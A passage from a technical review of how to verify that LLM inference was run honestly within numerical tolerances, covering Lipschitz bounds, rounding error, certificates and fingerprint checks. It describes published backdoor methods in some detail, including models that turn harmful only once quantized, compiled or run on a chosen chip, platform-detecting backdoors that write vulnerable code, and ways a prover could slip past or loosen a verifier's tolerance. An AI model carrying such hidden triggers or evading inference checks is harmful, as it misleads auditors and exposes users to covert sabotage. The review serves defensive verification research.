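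A verifier who recomputes the whole answer and compares the logits can skip this calculation, because that comparison measures the final difference directly. The bound matters when the verifier compares only activations partway through the model, or checks the computation in separate blocks, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes. In the block check, the verifier starts each block from the prover's recorded values, so the prover can add a new difference of ε in every block. If each of the 32 layers is a block, the total can reach 860,000ε with constants of 1.5 and 75ε with constants of 1.05. If no layer magnifies the differences, the total can still reach 32ε.

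### Why ordinary transformers have no useful bound

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks that move information between tokens and feed-forward blocks that process each token separately. Each block adds its result to its input, so if the block has a constant of c, the sum can have a constant of 1 + c. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a block with a constant of 1 can double a difference. Thirty-two doublings multiply it by 4.3 billion. Guaranteeing 1.05 per step would require each block to have a constant of no more than 0.05.

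Attention causes a further difficulty. Kim and colleagues proved that its standard form, dot-product self-attention, has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For each token, attention averages the vectors of the tokens in the text, weighting them by how well they line up with that token's own vector. If that vector is zero, all the weights are equal. Moving it slightly away from zero shifts weight toward some tokens and away from others, and the average moves faster the farther apart those tokens' vectors are. Spreading the vectors out ten times as far makes the average move a hundred times as fast, and this rate has no upper limit.

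But real inputs are not arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing global constant matters little in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. A tolerance has a similar effect, since it keeps altered activations close to the honest ones. For inputs of bounded size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that the constant grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises this limit tenfold. The paper also gives a separate limit for very long texts that does not depend on length.

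A finite bound can be far too large to use. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds how much an attention layer's output can change when its weights change. The bound is proportional to the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and to the cube of the layer's width. For a single layer with a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, and with no input or weight larger than 1, the bound is about 6.6 trillion times the largest change in any weight.

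Multiplying the constants of successive layers makes the bound looser still. The product is accurate only if the change that each layer magnifies most comes out in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) measured how loose the product could be for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. It was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than their lower bound, which was the greatest sensitivity they found on a sample of 200,000 images.

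The true value probably lies near the lower bound. Khromov and Singh also trained a network on a two-dimensional problem small enough to sample densely. Dense sampling gave a value of 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389.

In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derived a worst-case bound on the rounding error that accumulates through a whole transformer. The bound multiplies the effects of the blocks together. They compared it with the measured error of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, in 32-bit arithmetic, using a 64-bit run as the reference. The measured error grew slowly from block to block, but the magnification factors in the formula were so large that the researchers called the bound "practically vacuous". Training had made these factors 30 to 100 times as large as in a copy with random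 weights.

Their analysis also shows why errors grow more slowly in real models than a simple product suggests. Each block rescales its input to a standard size, so a given error matters less when the running total of the blocks' results is large. The worst-case error grows exponentially with depth if that total stays the same size, but only as a power of the depth if the total grows in proportion to depth.

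A verifier has recomputed the honest activations, so it only needs a bound that holds near them, rather than one that covers every possible input. These local bounds can be much smaller. For example, when a token attends almost entirely to one other token, slight changes hardly affect the weighted average that attention computes. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the pattern of attention to tighten the local bound. On 5,000 images, its bound was tighter than earlier ones across the layers of a large vision transformer. Budzinskiy and colleagues found local bounds that do not depend on the length of the text. These results apply to single attention layers, so a verifier would still have to multiply the bounds together across the model's layers.

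### Transformers with enforced constants

Developers could instead train models whose constants are small by design. Newhouse and colleagues adjust the weight matrices after every training step so that none can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. Instead of adding each block's output to its input, they take a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the input and 1/N on the output in a model with N layers. If every block has a constant of 1, so does the whole model, however deep it is. They also scale down the attention scores and remove layer normalization, which usually rescales the values entering each block.

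This worked well at a very small scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's plays, had a constant below 2 and a lower prediction error than a published baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. For a model with 145 million parameters, trained on ordinary internet text, accuracy fell sharply when the bound was small. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly. LipsFormer, an earlier design, replaces each part of the transformer with a version that has a finite constant, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

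| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Maximum stretch of 1 per matrix | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Maximum stretch of 8 per matrix | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Maximum stretch of 16 per matrix | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

Newhouse and colleagues had to allow a bound of 10^264 and train on four times as much text to match the baseline. They could not get high accuracy while keeping every block's constant at 1, and constants above 1 compound from block to block.

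Even the bound of 10 would give a verifier only a weak guarantee, because it limits the root mean square of the differences, a kind of average over all the values at one token position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole difference could fall on a single logit, which would then move by about 224 times that average. A tolerance of 0.001 on the model's input vectors could therefore let one logit move by 2.2, far more than the 0.01 or less that gives a strong guarantee.

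Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed transformers in which every block is a small step of gradient descent, which guarantees a limited Lipschitz constant. They proved that such models can approximate any function within a certain class that obeys the same limit, but they did not show that training would find an accurate approximation.

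*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tested constraints on weights in models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. Fixing the overall size of the weights while learning a separate scale lowered the final prediction error by about half a percent compared with a well-tuned unconstrained method. Orthogonality constraints, which make a matrix stretch different directions more equally, brought no further gain. Constraining the weights can therefore cause little or no loss of accuracy, even in models much larger than those Newhouse and colleagues tried. But a small bound for the whole model requires more than a limit on each matrix, and Newhouse and colleagues' results suggest that these other requirements are what reduce accuracy.

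### From bounds to attacks

A huge upper bound does not rule out a harmful change within the tolerance, but it also does not show that a tamperer could make one. In the model with a bound of 10^264, the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. Newhouse and colleagues took this as a sign that the bound may be loose.

Low measured sensitivity does not guarantee protection against tampering either. When Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images to which another classifier was most sensitive, the classifier's sensitivity rose by less than a factor of two. This suggests that ordinary data can reveal roughly how sensitive a model is to changes in its input. But a tamperer can also alter activations and weights, and can search for the most damaging combination. In the two-layer example, coordinated weight changes achieve the worst case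 for the chosen input. For a full-size model, the true worst case lies between the measured sensitivity and the bound, and only attempts to attack the model can narrow that range.

The size of the change in the output is also an imperfect guide to harm. A tiny change can alter the chosen token when the top candidates are nearly tied, and a large change in activations may do nothing if later layers are insensitive to its direction.

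Rounding can also undermine a bound that is mathematically correct. A Lipschitz bound normally assumes exact arithmetic, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that a network running in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant. However close two inputs are, rounding can still push their outputs apart by a fixed amount. A sound guarantee therefore needs a separate allowance for rounding:

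change in the output ≤ K × change in the input + rounding allowance

For ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error is tiny. Murray found inputs that violated a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic, but only when the guarantee covered changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3, a search starting from real test images found no violations.

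Murray then gave an attacker control of the weights. The attacker added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps almost perfectly cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times as large as before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same method broke 7.9% of the guarantees for a classifier of color photographs.

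A prover who designs the declared model could use this trick to get a looser tolerance. If the model contains large numbers that cancel, honest runs on different chips will disagree more, and a verifier who sets the tolerance from those runs will make it too loose. The verifier can guard against this by limiting how much honest runs of a declared model may disagree, or by measuring the disagreement on a model from a source it trusts.

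### Certificates against altered weights

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's answer. The Lipschitz version checks whether the top answer's lead over each rival is larger than the most that any such change could reduce it. The check takes milliseconds per input, and according to Murray, researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. These certificates cover changes to the input, and certificates against changes to the weights are far less developed.

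In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) worked out how altered weights can shrink the gap between a feed-forward network's scores for two classes. They also designed a training objective that makes this gap more robust, but their work does not determine exactly how much altered weights can shrink it in a particular network.

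*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification tool that does give exact answers about attacks that flip bits in the memory holding the weights. The tool first treats the altered weight as a range and calculates which outputs the network could reach. If that is inconclusive, it turns the question into an optimization problem that a standard solver can settle exactly. The networks, which either recognized handwritten digits or gave collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. A single feed-forward block in a 4,096-wide language model typically has more than 10,000.

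By default, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters only one weight, but by a large amount. For example, flipping one bit can turn a stored 85 into −43. A tolerance on weights instead allows a tiny change in every weight at once, which is much harder to certify.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether any weights within the tolerance, together with some allowed input, would produce a specified unsafe output. When the weights are fixed and the network has no nonlinear steps, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. When the weights can vary, each one multiplies an activation that is also unknown, so the equations are no longer linear. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution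 in real numbers, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and probably harder.

Proving that no tampering within the tolerance is harmful remains just as hard when the tolerance shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights, so Wurm concludes that tightening the tolerance does not help. A tighter tolerance still leaves the tamperer fewer options, but proving that none of them is harmful is no easier in general. Wurm's proof relies on networks in which some weights appear in two places, and it concerns the hardest cases. Approximate methods may still certify particular networks, but they will sometimes be inconclusive.

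Wurm notes that engineers who worry about faulty memory generally rely on redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of certificates. A verifier can likewise check stored weights by comparing hashes instead of using certificates.

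## Experiments that changed behavior through rounding-sized differences

Finding models that behave differently even though their numbers are close is one way to narrow the gap between measured sensitivity and the worst case. In most of these experiments, the attacker prepared the model in advance, and the harmful behavior then appeared on an honest computer. A prover who tampers after declaring a model has a different task, so the results apply only partly to a verifier's tolerance.

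### Guarantees that failed in real arithmetic

Some early examples concern certifiers, the programs that issue robustness certificates. Many are designed as if computer arithmetic were exact. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone can exploit rounding errors to design a network whose actual robustness differs from what the certifier calculates.

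Networks that weren't designed to fail can be vulnerable too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained small classifiers of handwritten digits and color photographs, and picked images for which a certifier could only just guarantee the answer. They then searched the region covered by each guarantee for an image that the network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each dataset on five software implementations of the same network and found one in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of which involved color photographs.

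The search always succeeded when the correct class led by less than 0.00000083, and it never succeeded when the lead was more than 0.00032. In 18 cases, the mismatch between the certifier's arithmetic and the network's was enough by itself. These are near ties, like those where a small change in logits can change which token a language model picks.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of certifying a slightly larger region than necessary, because nothing guarantees that the margin will be large enough. A certifier can instead track the possible rounding errors, but its proof then covers only the implementation it models. Switching to a faster method of calculation or a lower-precision chip would invalidate the proof. A network's designer could exploit this by making the network behave as certified in one environment and differently in another.

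They also describe a way to remove the errors altogether. If the weights and activations can take only widely spaced values, every exact result is a multiple of a fixed step. As long as that step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the software can recover the exact value by rounding each result to the nearest multiple. Every implementation would then produce identical bits.

### Behavior that appears after quantization

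Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes models that work normally at full precision but become useless, or start responding to a backdoor trigger, once the user quantizes them. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from small image classifiers to language models.

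The attack works because quantization discards information. A 4-bit format has at most 16 values, so each value stands for a range of original weights, and a vast number of full-precision models turn into the same quantized model. An attacker can therefore look for a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes harmful when quantized. Such a model need not exist, but Egashira and colleagues found one for every model they tried, at sizes between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each attack worked in three common formats at once, one 8-bit and two 4-bit. The table shows how often the attacked models misbehaved, with NF4 as the 4-bit format.

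| Behavior | Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with a security flaw | StarCoder-3b | 17.4% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Writes code with a security flaw | Phi-2 | 2.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| Refuses a harmless instruction | Gemma-2b | 0.7% | 25.9% | 30.5% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0.1% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.3% | 72.3% | 51.2% |

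Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed little. At full precision, the attacked StarCoder-3b wrote secure code more often than the original (83% of the time, compared with 71%), which would make it attractive to download. Phi-3-mini's safety training did not protect it.

In the study, the attack was stronger on the model that gave the attacker more room. The quantization formats scale their steps to the largest weight in each block, and Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, so the ranges available to the attacker were almost twice as wide in Phi-2. The attack opened a gap of up to 80 percentage points between how often the full-precision and quantized versions of Phi-2 wrote secure code, compared with 56 points for StarCoder-1b. The attack on StarCoder-1b was still severe, even with about half the room. The two models also differ in size and training, so this comparison only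 suggests that the extra room made the attack stronger.

The best defense Egashira and colleagues tested was adding random noise to the weights before quantizing them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of the 8-bit Phi-2's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5% without lowering the model's benchmark scores. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's ability to program. The right amount probably varies between models, and the researchers caution that noise may have side effects that benchmarks don't detect.

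Later work has made the attack more practical. *Mind the Gap* (2025) attacks GGUF, a file format that many people use to run language models on their own computers. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops a new way to train in the harmful behavior and then remove it from the full-precision version. Most of these attacks require the attacker to control the whole model or the quantization software. But according to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), an attacker needs only a disguised adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust.

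*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the attack to agents, models that act by calling software tools. The researchers placed a trigger in the output of a tool that Qwen3.5-9B was using. The quantized model carried out the attack in all 30 trials, and the 16-bit version in none. In another test, two servers loaded byte-identical weight files, but one was set to quantize the weights to 4 bits as it ran. Only that server's model misbehaved. A hash of the stored weights would have matched on both servers, so a prover has to declare the number format as well as the weights.

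Forcing the agent's tool calls into a fixed format stopped it from choosing the wrong tool, but not from passing harmful instructions to the right one. *AGENTQ* recommends running the same model at full precision and in each quantized format, and treating any difference in behavior as a warning. *ReQOR* (2026) instead tries to repair the internal changes that quantization causes on ordinary inputs. The defender does not need to know whether anyone has attacked the model or what the harmful behavior might be.

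### Backdoors that a compiler activates

A compiler translates a model into a faster program for a particular chip. It merges operations and rearranges the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured the effect in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), using three ordinary image classifiers and three official, unmodified compilers. On 100 test images for each, compilation changed the outputs by less than about a millionth and never changed an answer.

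They then built image classifiers in which a trigger worked only after compilation. Across six classifiers, three compilers and two types of hardware, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer about as often as random guessing would before compilation, and 96.6% to 100% of the time afterward. On images without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on two small language models that classify text.

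Such a small difference can matter because neural networks contain thresholds. Many activation functions pass on positive values and block negative ones. If a value lies almost exactly at the threshold, rounding determines whether it gets through, and an attacker can train the later layers to turn that difference of a millionth into a large one.

Chen and colleagues ran four backdoor detectors on the uncompiled models, and all four gave them scores similar to those of clean models. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate on three classifiers to 24%, 18% and 5%, still above the 10%, 10% and 1% expected for a clean model. The attack was less successful in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit or 16-bit, so smaller rounding errors made it somewhat harder.

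They also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found "natural triggers" in 31. They adjusted an image until a model's top two answers were nearly tied and checked that compiling the model changed its answer. They then found which parts of the image could change the answer in at least 80% of tests when the rest of the image was randomized. The result mainly shows that near ties can also be found in ordinary models, although the name "natural triggers" suggests a hidden backdoor. The triggers were large, so an attacker would have to control most of the image to use one.

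### Backdoors that a chip activates

Differences between chips can serve the same purpose. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that they classified one chosen image differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. They tested three classifiers on five GPU setups from three generations. The success rate was above 94% for nearly every pair of setups, and the altered classifiers typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

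The one exception was a pair of setups that used the same model of chip, where one setup also ran software that divides the chip among several users. For one classifier, the two setups gave identical bits, and in 32-bit arithmetic the attack never succeeded because there was no numerical difference to trigger it.

Merely shrinking the difference achieved much less. The rounding steps of 32-bit arithmetic are 65,536 times as fine as those of bfloat16, but the attack's success rate fell only from almost 100% to between 94% and 98% for one classifier and stayed at 100% for another. The attacker can compensate for smaller rounding errors by moving the chosen image closer to the point where the classifier's answer changes. This is some of the clearest evidence that reducing ordinary rounding differences alone does not protect against someone who can alter the model beforehand.

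The attack affects only images the attacker chose in advance. Its success rate fell as Möller and colleagues added more images to the same classifier, and it became ineffective beyond four. Singling out one GPU while leaving all the others unaffected was also harder, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

They tested four defenses:

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the input | Little effect up to about 1,000 times the smallest possible rounding step, then a rapid decline in success |
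| Change the batch size | From no effect to complete protection, depending on the classifier and GPUs |
| Run a 32-bit model partly in lower precision | Success falls to 10–25% |
| Train further on clean data | Success falls below 6% after one step and below 1% after three |

Further training worked far better here than against the compiler attack. A backdoor that depends on one image's near tie is fragile, because almost any change to the weights moves the tie. The compiler attack uses a trigger that the model has learned to respond to on any image.

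### Language models that recognize their platform

A near tie on one chosen input is of little use against a language model that answers millions of different prompts. In *FloatDoor* (2026), Loose, Mächtle and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to detect which platform it was running on, whatever the prompt. They added one adapter that magnifies the numerical difference between platforms into a consistent signal, and another that makes the model's answers depend on that signal. The platforms included NVIDIA GPUs, Google's AI chips, and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba.

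Given identical prompts, the model was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed similar across platforms. An auditor who tested the model on a different chip could therefore judge it safe without learning much about how it would behave for users.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, similarly used the difference between ordinary and optimized software. Their backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger and the software is optimized. They tested seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no decisions about sentiment, medical treatment, robot actions and tool use. The backdoor's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4% across three types of optimization, one of which was 8-bit quantization. The success rate varied widely when they moved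 the model to another serving program. The best of their three defenses reduced it to at most 2%.

In both studies, the researchers had to strengthen the signal before they could use it. According to Wang and colleagues, the natural differences are so small and irregular that it is hard to make a model respond to them through ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who wants a language model to reliably behave differently on two honest computers therefore has to modify the model first.

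### How the differences compare with tolerances

These attacks use differences of very different sizes. Quantization changes the numbers far more than a change of chip does, at least at 4 bits. Suppose a block of 64 weights follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The largest will typically be about 2.6σ, and an evenly spaced 4-bit format has seven steps between zero and that value. The typical rounding error is the size of a step divided by √12:

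4-bit: (2.6σ / 7) / √12 ≈ 0.11σ

For 8 bits, with 127 steps and a row of 4,096 weights whose largest is about 3.8σ, it is much smaller:

8-bit: (3.8σ / 127) / √12 ≈ 0.009σ

Because these errors are roughly random, the result of a dot product changes by about the same proportion. A single matrix multiplication changes each result by around 11% of its typical size with 4-bit weights and around 0.9% with 8-bit weights. The activations that Shi and colleagues compared between two chips differed by 0.4% to 0.9% after the chips had already run a fifth of the model.

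A verifier who sets the tolerance just above the noise between chips should easily notice 4-bit weights, and tests confirm this. Given 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from one using 4-bit weights, the check designed by Karvonen and colleagues would score the quantized output as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. A prover who declares one of the full-precision models from the quantization experiments but runs the harmful 4-bit version is unlikely to pass.

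Eight-bit quantization can be hard to detect. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests a check on providers who promise a 16-bit model but serve a quantized one. The check reliably flagged both 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. But for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the false alarm rate set at 1%, it caught the 8-bit version only 11% of the time on mathematics, 4% on code and 45% on general questions. A tighter tolerance can help substantially in this range, because the tampering is close in size to the numerical noise from an honest provider. The attacks by Egashira and colleagues show that an undetected substitution could do more harm than a small loss of quality.

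The compiler and chip attacks rely on the same rounding differences that occur in honest runs, so no tolerance can exclude those differences and still accept honest runs. However, the differences may not stay small. A model that writes secure code on one platform and vulnerable code on another will also produce very different logits on the two. If the verifier recomputes the answer on the other platform, even a loose check should detect this.

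Which part of the model the verifier checks also matters. Loose and colleagues left the first eight of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers unchanged and built up the signal by the 14th. Comparing activations a fifth of the way through, as Shi and colleagues did, would show only the usual differences between chips, but comparing the logits would expose the change. Comparing logits does not help against the image classifiers that Möller and colleagues altered, because their two top answers are nearly tied and can swap while every logit stays within the honest range.

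### Before and after the declaration

As with any backdoor in the declared model, the prover can run exactly what it declared and still produce the harmful answer. A verifier with the same hardware and software would get the same answer, so even a tolerance of zero would not prevent this kind of attack.

A verifier with a different chip might see a mismatch, but that would not show that the prover had done anything wrong. The prover could truthfully say that it ran the declared model and that the hardware caused the difference. If the prover also supplied the model, it might have planned this from the start. If the verifier had set its tolerance by running the backdoored model on several chips, the magnified differences could have loosened that tolerance, much as in Murray's example of large numbers that cancel.

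An exact match can help here if the verifier ties it to the audited configuration. Suppose an auditor tests the model with a particular chip, compiler and number format, and the verifier then accepts only results that match that configuration's output in every bit. A backdoor that needs a different chip, compiler or number format then can't activate unnoticed on an input that the verifier checks. The failure of the attack on the two GPU setups that produced identical bits supports this. The audit still has to be good enough to find any backdoor that works in the tested configuration, since an exact match would reproduce that too.

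A tolerance can limit tampering after the declaration, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence about that kind of tampering. The attackers could retrain the model, sometimes for many steps, until a tiny difference was enough to change its behavior. Someone who has already committed to a clean model can't retrain it, so they have to find places where it is already sensitive, such as near ties, or coordinate many small changes so that they add up. When Chen and colleagues compiled ordinary classifiers, the answers stayed the same on all the test images. This suggests that random differences of about a millionth rarely matter to an unprepared model, though deliberately chosen changes of the same size still might.

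## Tests of inference checks against tampering

A prover who has committed to a clean model can tamper only while running it. A prover who wants to save money may secretly substitute a cheaper model or a lower-precision copy, regardless of how large the numerical differences are. One who wants a particular wrong answer can use a tolerance-aware attack, looking up the tolerance and searching for changes that stay within it. Researchers have widely tested inference checks against careless substitution but have tried only a handful of tolerance-aware attacks.

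### How three checks set their tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks inference using small fingerprints of a model's last layer of activations. After every 32 new tokens, the prover picks out the 128 activations with the largest magnitude, out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and encodes their positions and values in a 258-byte polynomial. The verifier runs the declared model over the finished text, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the prover's values, which it reads off the polynomial at those positions.

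Large activations make a better fingerprint because rounding mostly distorts small ones, which often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel. Across 2,000 prompts, the exponent, which sets a floating-point number's scale as a power of two, matched between honest runs for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

In bfloat16, the verifier rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the mantissas and rejects the fingerprint if their mean difference exceeds 10 steps or their median difference exceeds 8. Ong and colleagues chose these thresholds based on the errors in their own runs. The exponent limit of 38 falls between the worst honest run, which had 28 mismatches, and the mildest altered prompt they tried, which had 67.

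This tolerance is loose. A bfloat16 mantissa has 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so 10 steps amount to 4–8% of a value. Each mismatched exponent counts as one error, however far off the value is. A fingerprint could therefore pass with most of its values off by several percent and 38 off by any amount. For 32-bit arithmetic, the limit on the average mantissa difference is about 2,500 times tighter.

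Karvonen and colleagues apply their tolerance to an average over many tokens. One of their checks scores the gap between the prover's token and the verifier's own choice, and the other scores the distance between compressed activations. The researchers collected these scores from honest runs on different chips and different numbers of GPUs, capped the most extreme ones, and averaged the rest in batches. The verifier then sets the threshold so that 1% of honest batches exceed it. A well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

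Yao and colleagues give every operation in the model its own tolerance. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded the distribution of differences in each operation's output. At each percentile, the tolerance is three times the largest difference they saw. A prover therefore can't shift every value by the largest allowed difference, because the median difference has a lower limit.

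If a challenger recomputes the answer and gets a result that differs too much from the prover's, the two look for the operation responsible. The prover splits the model's operations into consecutive pieces and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the pieces and picks the first one whose output differs by more than the tolerance, thereby accepting all earlier pieces. They then split that piece in the same way, until a single operation is left. For Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, splitting in two each time took 13 steps and required at most about as much computing from the challenger as one run of the model.

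### Proven bounds and measured thresholds

Once a dispute has narrowed to one operation, the verifier needs to know how much rounding error to expect from it. Each 32-bit addition or multiplication can be wrong by a fraction of up to u = 2^−24. In a sum of n terms, the errors could in principle all point the same way:

worst-case error ≤ n × u × (sum of the terms' sizes)

If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, they mostly cancel, as in the random walk described earlier:

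typical error ≈ √n × u × (sum of the terms' sizes)

For a sum of 4,096 terms, the factor multiplying the terms' sizes is about 2.4 × 10^−4 in the worst case and 3.8 × 10^−6 typically. Yao and colleagues allow four times the typical figure, or 1.5 × 10^−5. If the errors are independent, at least 99.93% of sums will stay within that limit.

In the earlier example of a dot product with 4,096 terms and a typical result of 1.28, the sizes of the terms add up to about 52. The worst-case bound would let a tamperer move the result by 0.013, or 1% of its typical size. The probabilistic bound would allow 0.0008, or 0.06%. For the two transformers that Yao and colleagues tested, measured differences between chips were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds, partly because positive and negative terms cancel.

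The worst-case bound can't falsely flag an honest prover. It holds for any chip that follows the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic, including chips that don't exist yet, and requires no calibration or voting. The probabilistic bound provides less certainty. An output with a million values could have hundreds outside the limit without contradicting the 99.93% guarantee, although real errors are usually far smaller than the limit.

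Measured thresholds leave a tamperer much less room, but they apply only to the chips, software and inputs used in calibration. A new chip or library version can push an honest prover over the limit until someone recalibrates. Yao and colleagues' method also requires a committee with an honest majority to rerun the disputed operation and vote on it. They found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

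Ong and colleagues warn that a dishonest customer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors. If the verifier responds by loosening the threshold, tampering also becomes harder to detect.

### Careless substitution

All three checks do well against provers who don't try to hide. When Ong and colleagues swapped one model for another among four with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at least 125 of the 128 exponents differed every time. They also added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model to always praise tacos, and every altered run failed the check. A verifier using 32-bit arithmetic always caught a prover using bfloat16. Ong and colleagues recorded no false alarms and no missed tampering, and the check added 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token for the prover.

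The check is fast enough for real use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on text generated by untrusted machines around the world. Validators check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the machines generate the text, and can check just a random sample. The machines' owners earn rewards for valid work but pay penalties if it is invalid.

The perfect record depends on how crude the tampering was. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect minor prompt changes and light retraining to be much harder to catch. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tested the fingerprints against 100 attacks, each with 10 random seeds. The fingerprints caught nearly all the attacks that used the taco prompt, but the paper's own method improved detection by 12% against injected noise and by 48% against forged prompts. The method's creators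 had an interest in finding cases where it did better, but the gap for forged prompts is large.

A tighter threshold would recover some of this. Karvonen and colleagues say that the original threshold, which has to suit every model, fails to detect small departures such as quantization. When they calibrated a separate threshold for each model, they could detect 4-bit weights within a few tokens using the same kind of fingerprint.

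Their own token check needs more text because most tokens match even when the prover cheats. The table shows how often the check scored a tampered batch as more suspicious than an honest one, so 50% is chance level. The results are for Qwen3-30B, their noisiest model, with honest runs pooled from two types of chip. The cache holds what the model has computed about earlier tokens.

| Departure from the declared settings | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
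|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit cache | 83.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

Comparing activations is much faster. Two tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights 99.97% of the time, and 16 were enough to identify the 8-bit cache.

These tests also show roughly how much numerical noise between honest runs hinders detection. To detect the 8-bit cache with near-perfect accuracy and few false alarms, the prover had to send 0.28 bytes of compressed activations per token when both sides used H200 chips, and 7.25 bytes when the prover used an A100 and the verifier an H200. The extra noise between different chips meant that detecting the same tampering took 26 times as much data.

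How the verifier combines the evidence can matter as much as the threshold. In one test, the prover chose 1% of its tokens by picking at random between the two most likely candidates. The average score missed this on Qwen3-30B because thousands of good tokens diluted the effect of the few bad ones. A score that used only the most extreme gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. A verifier would have to run both scores, since a tamperer can make either many small changes or a few large ones.

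### Tampering that aims at the score

Some designers leave tolerance-aware attacks out of scope. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), for example, treats any change within its calibrated error budget as floating-point noise, not as a detectable attack. This definition is consistent, but it leaves open whether such a change could do harm.

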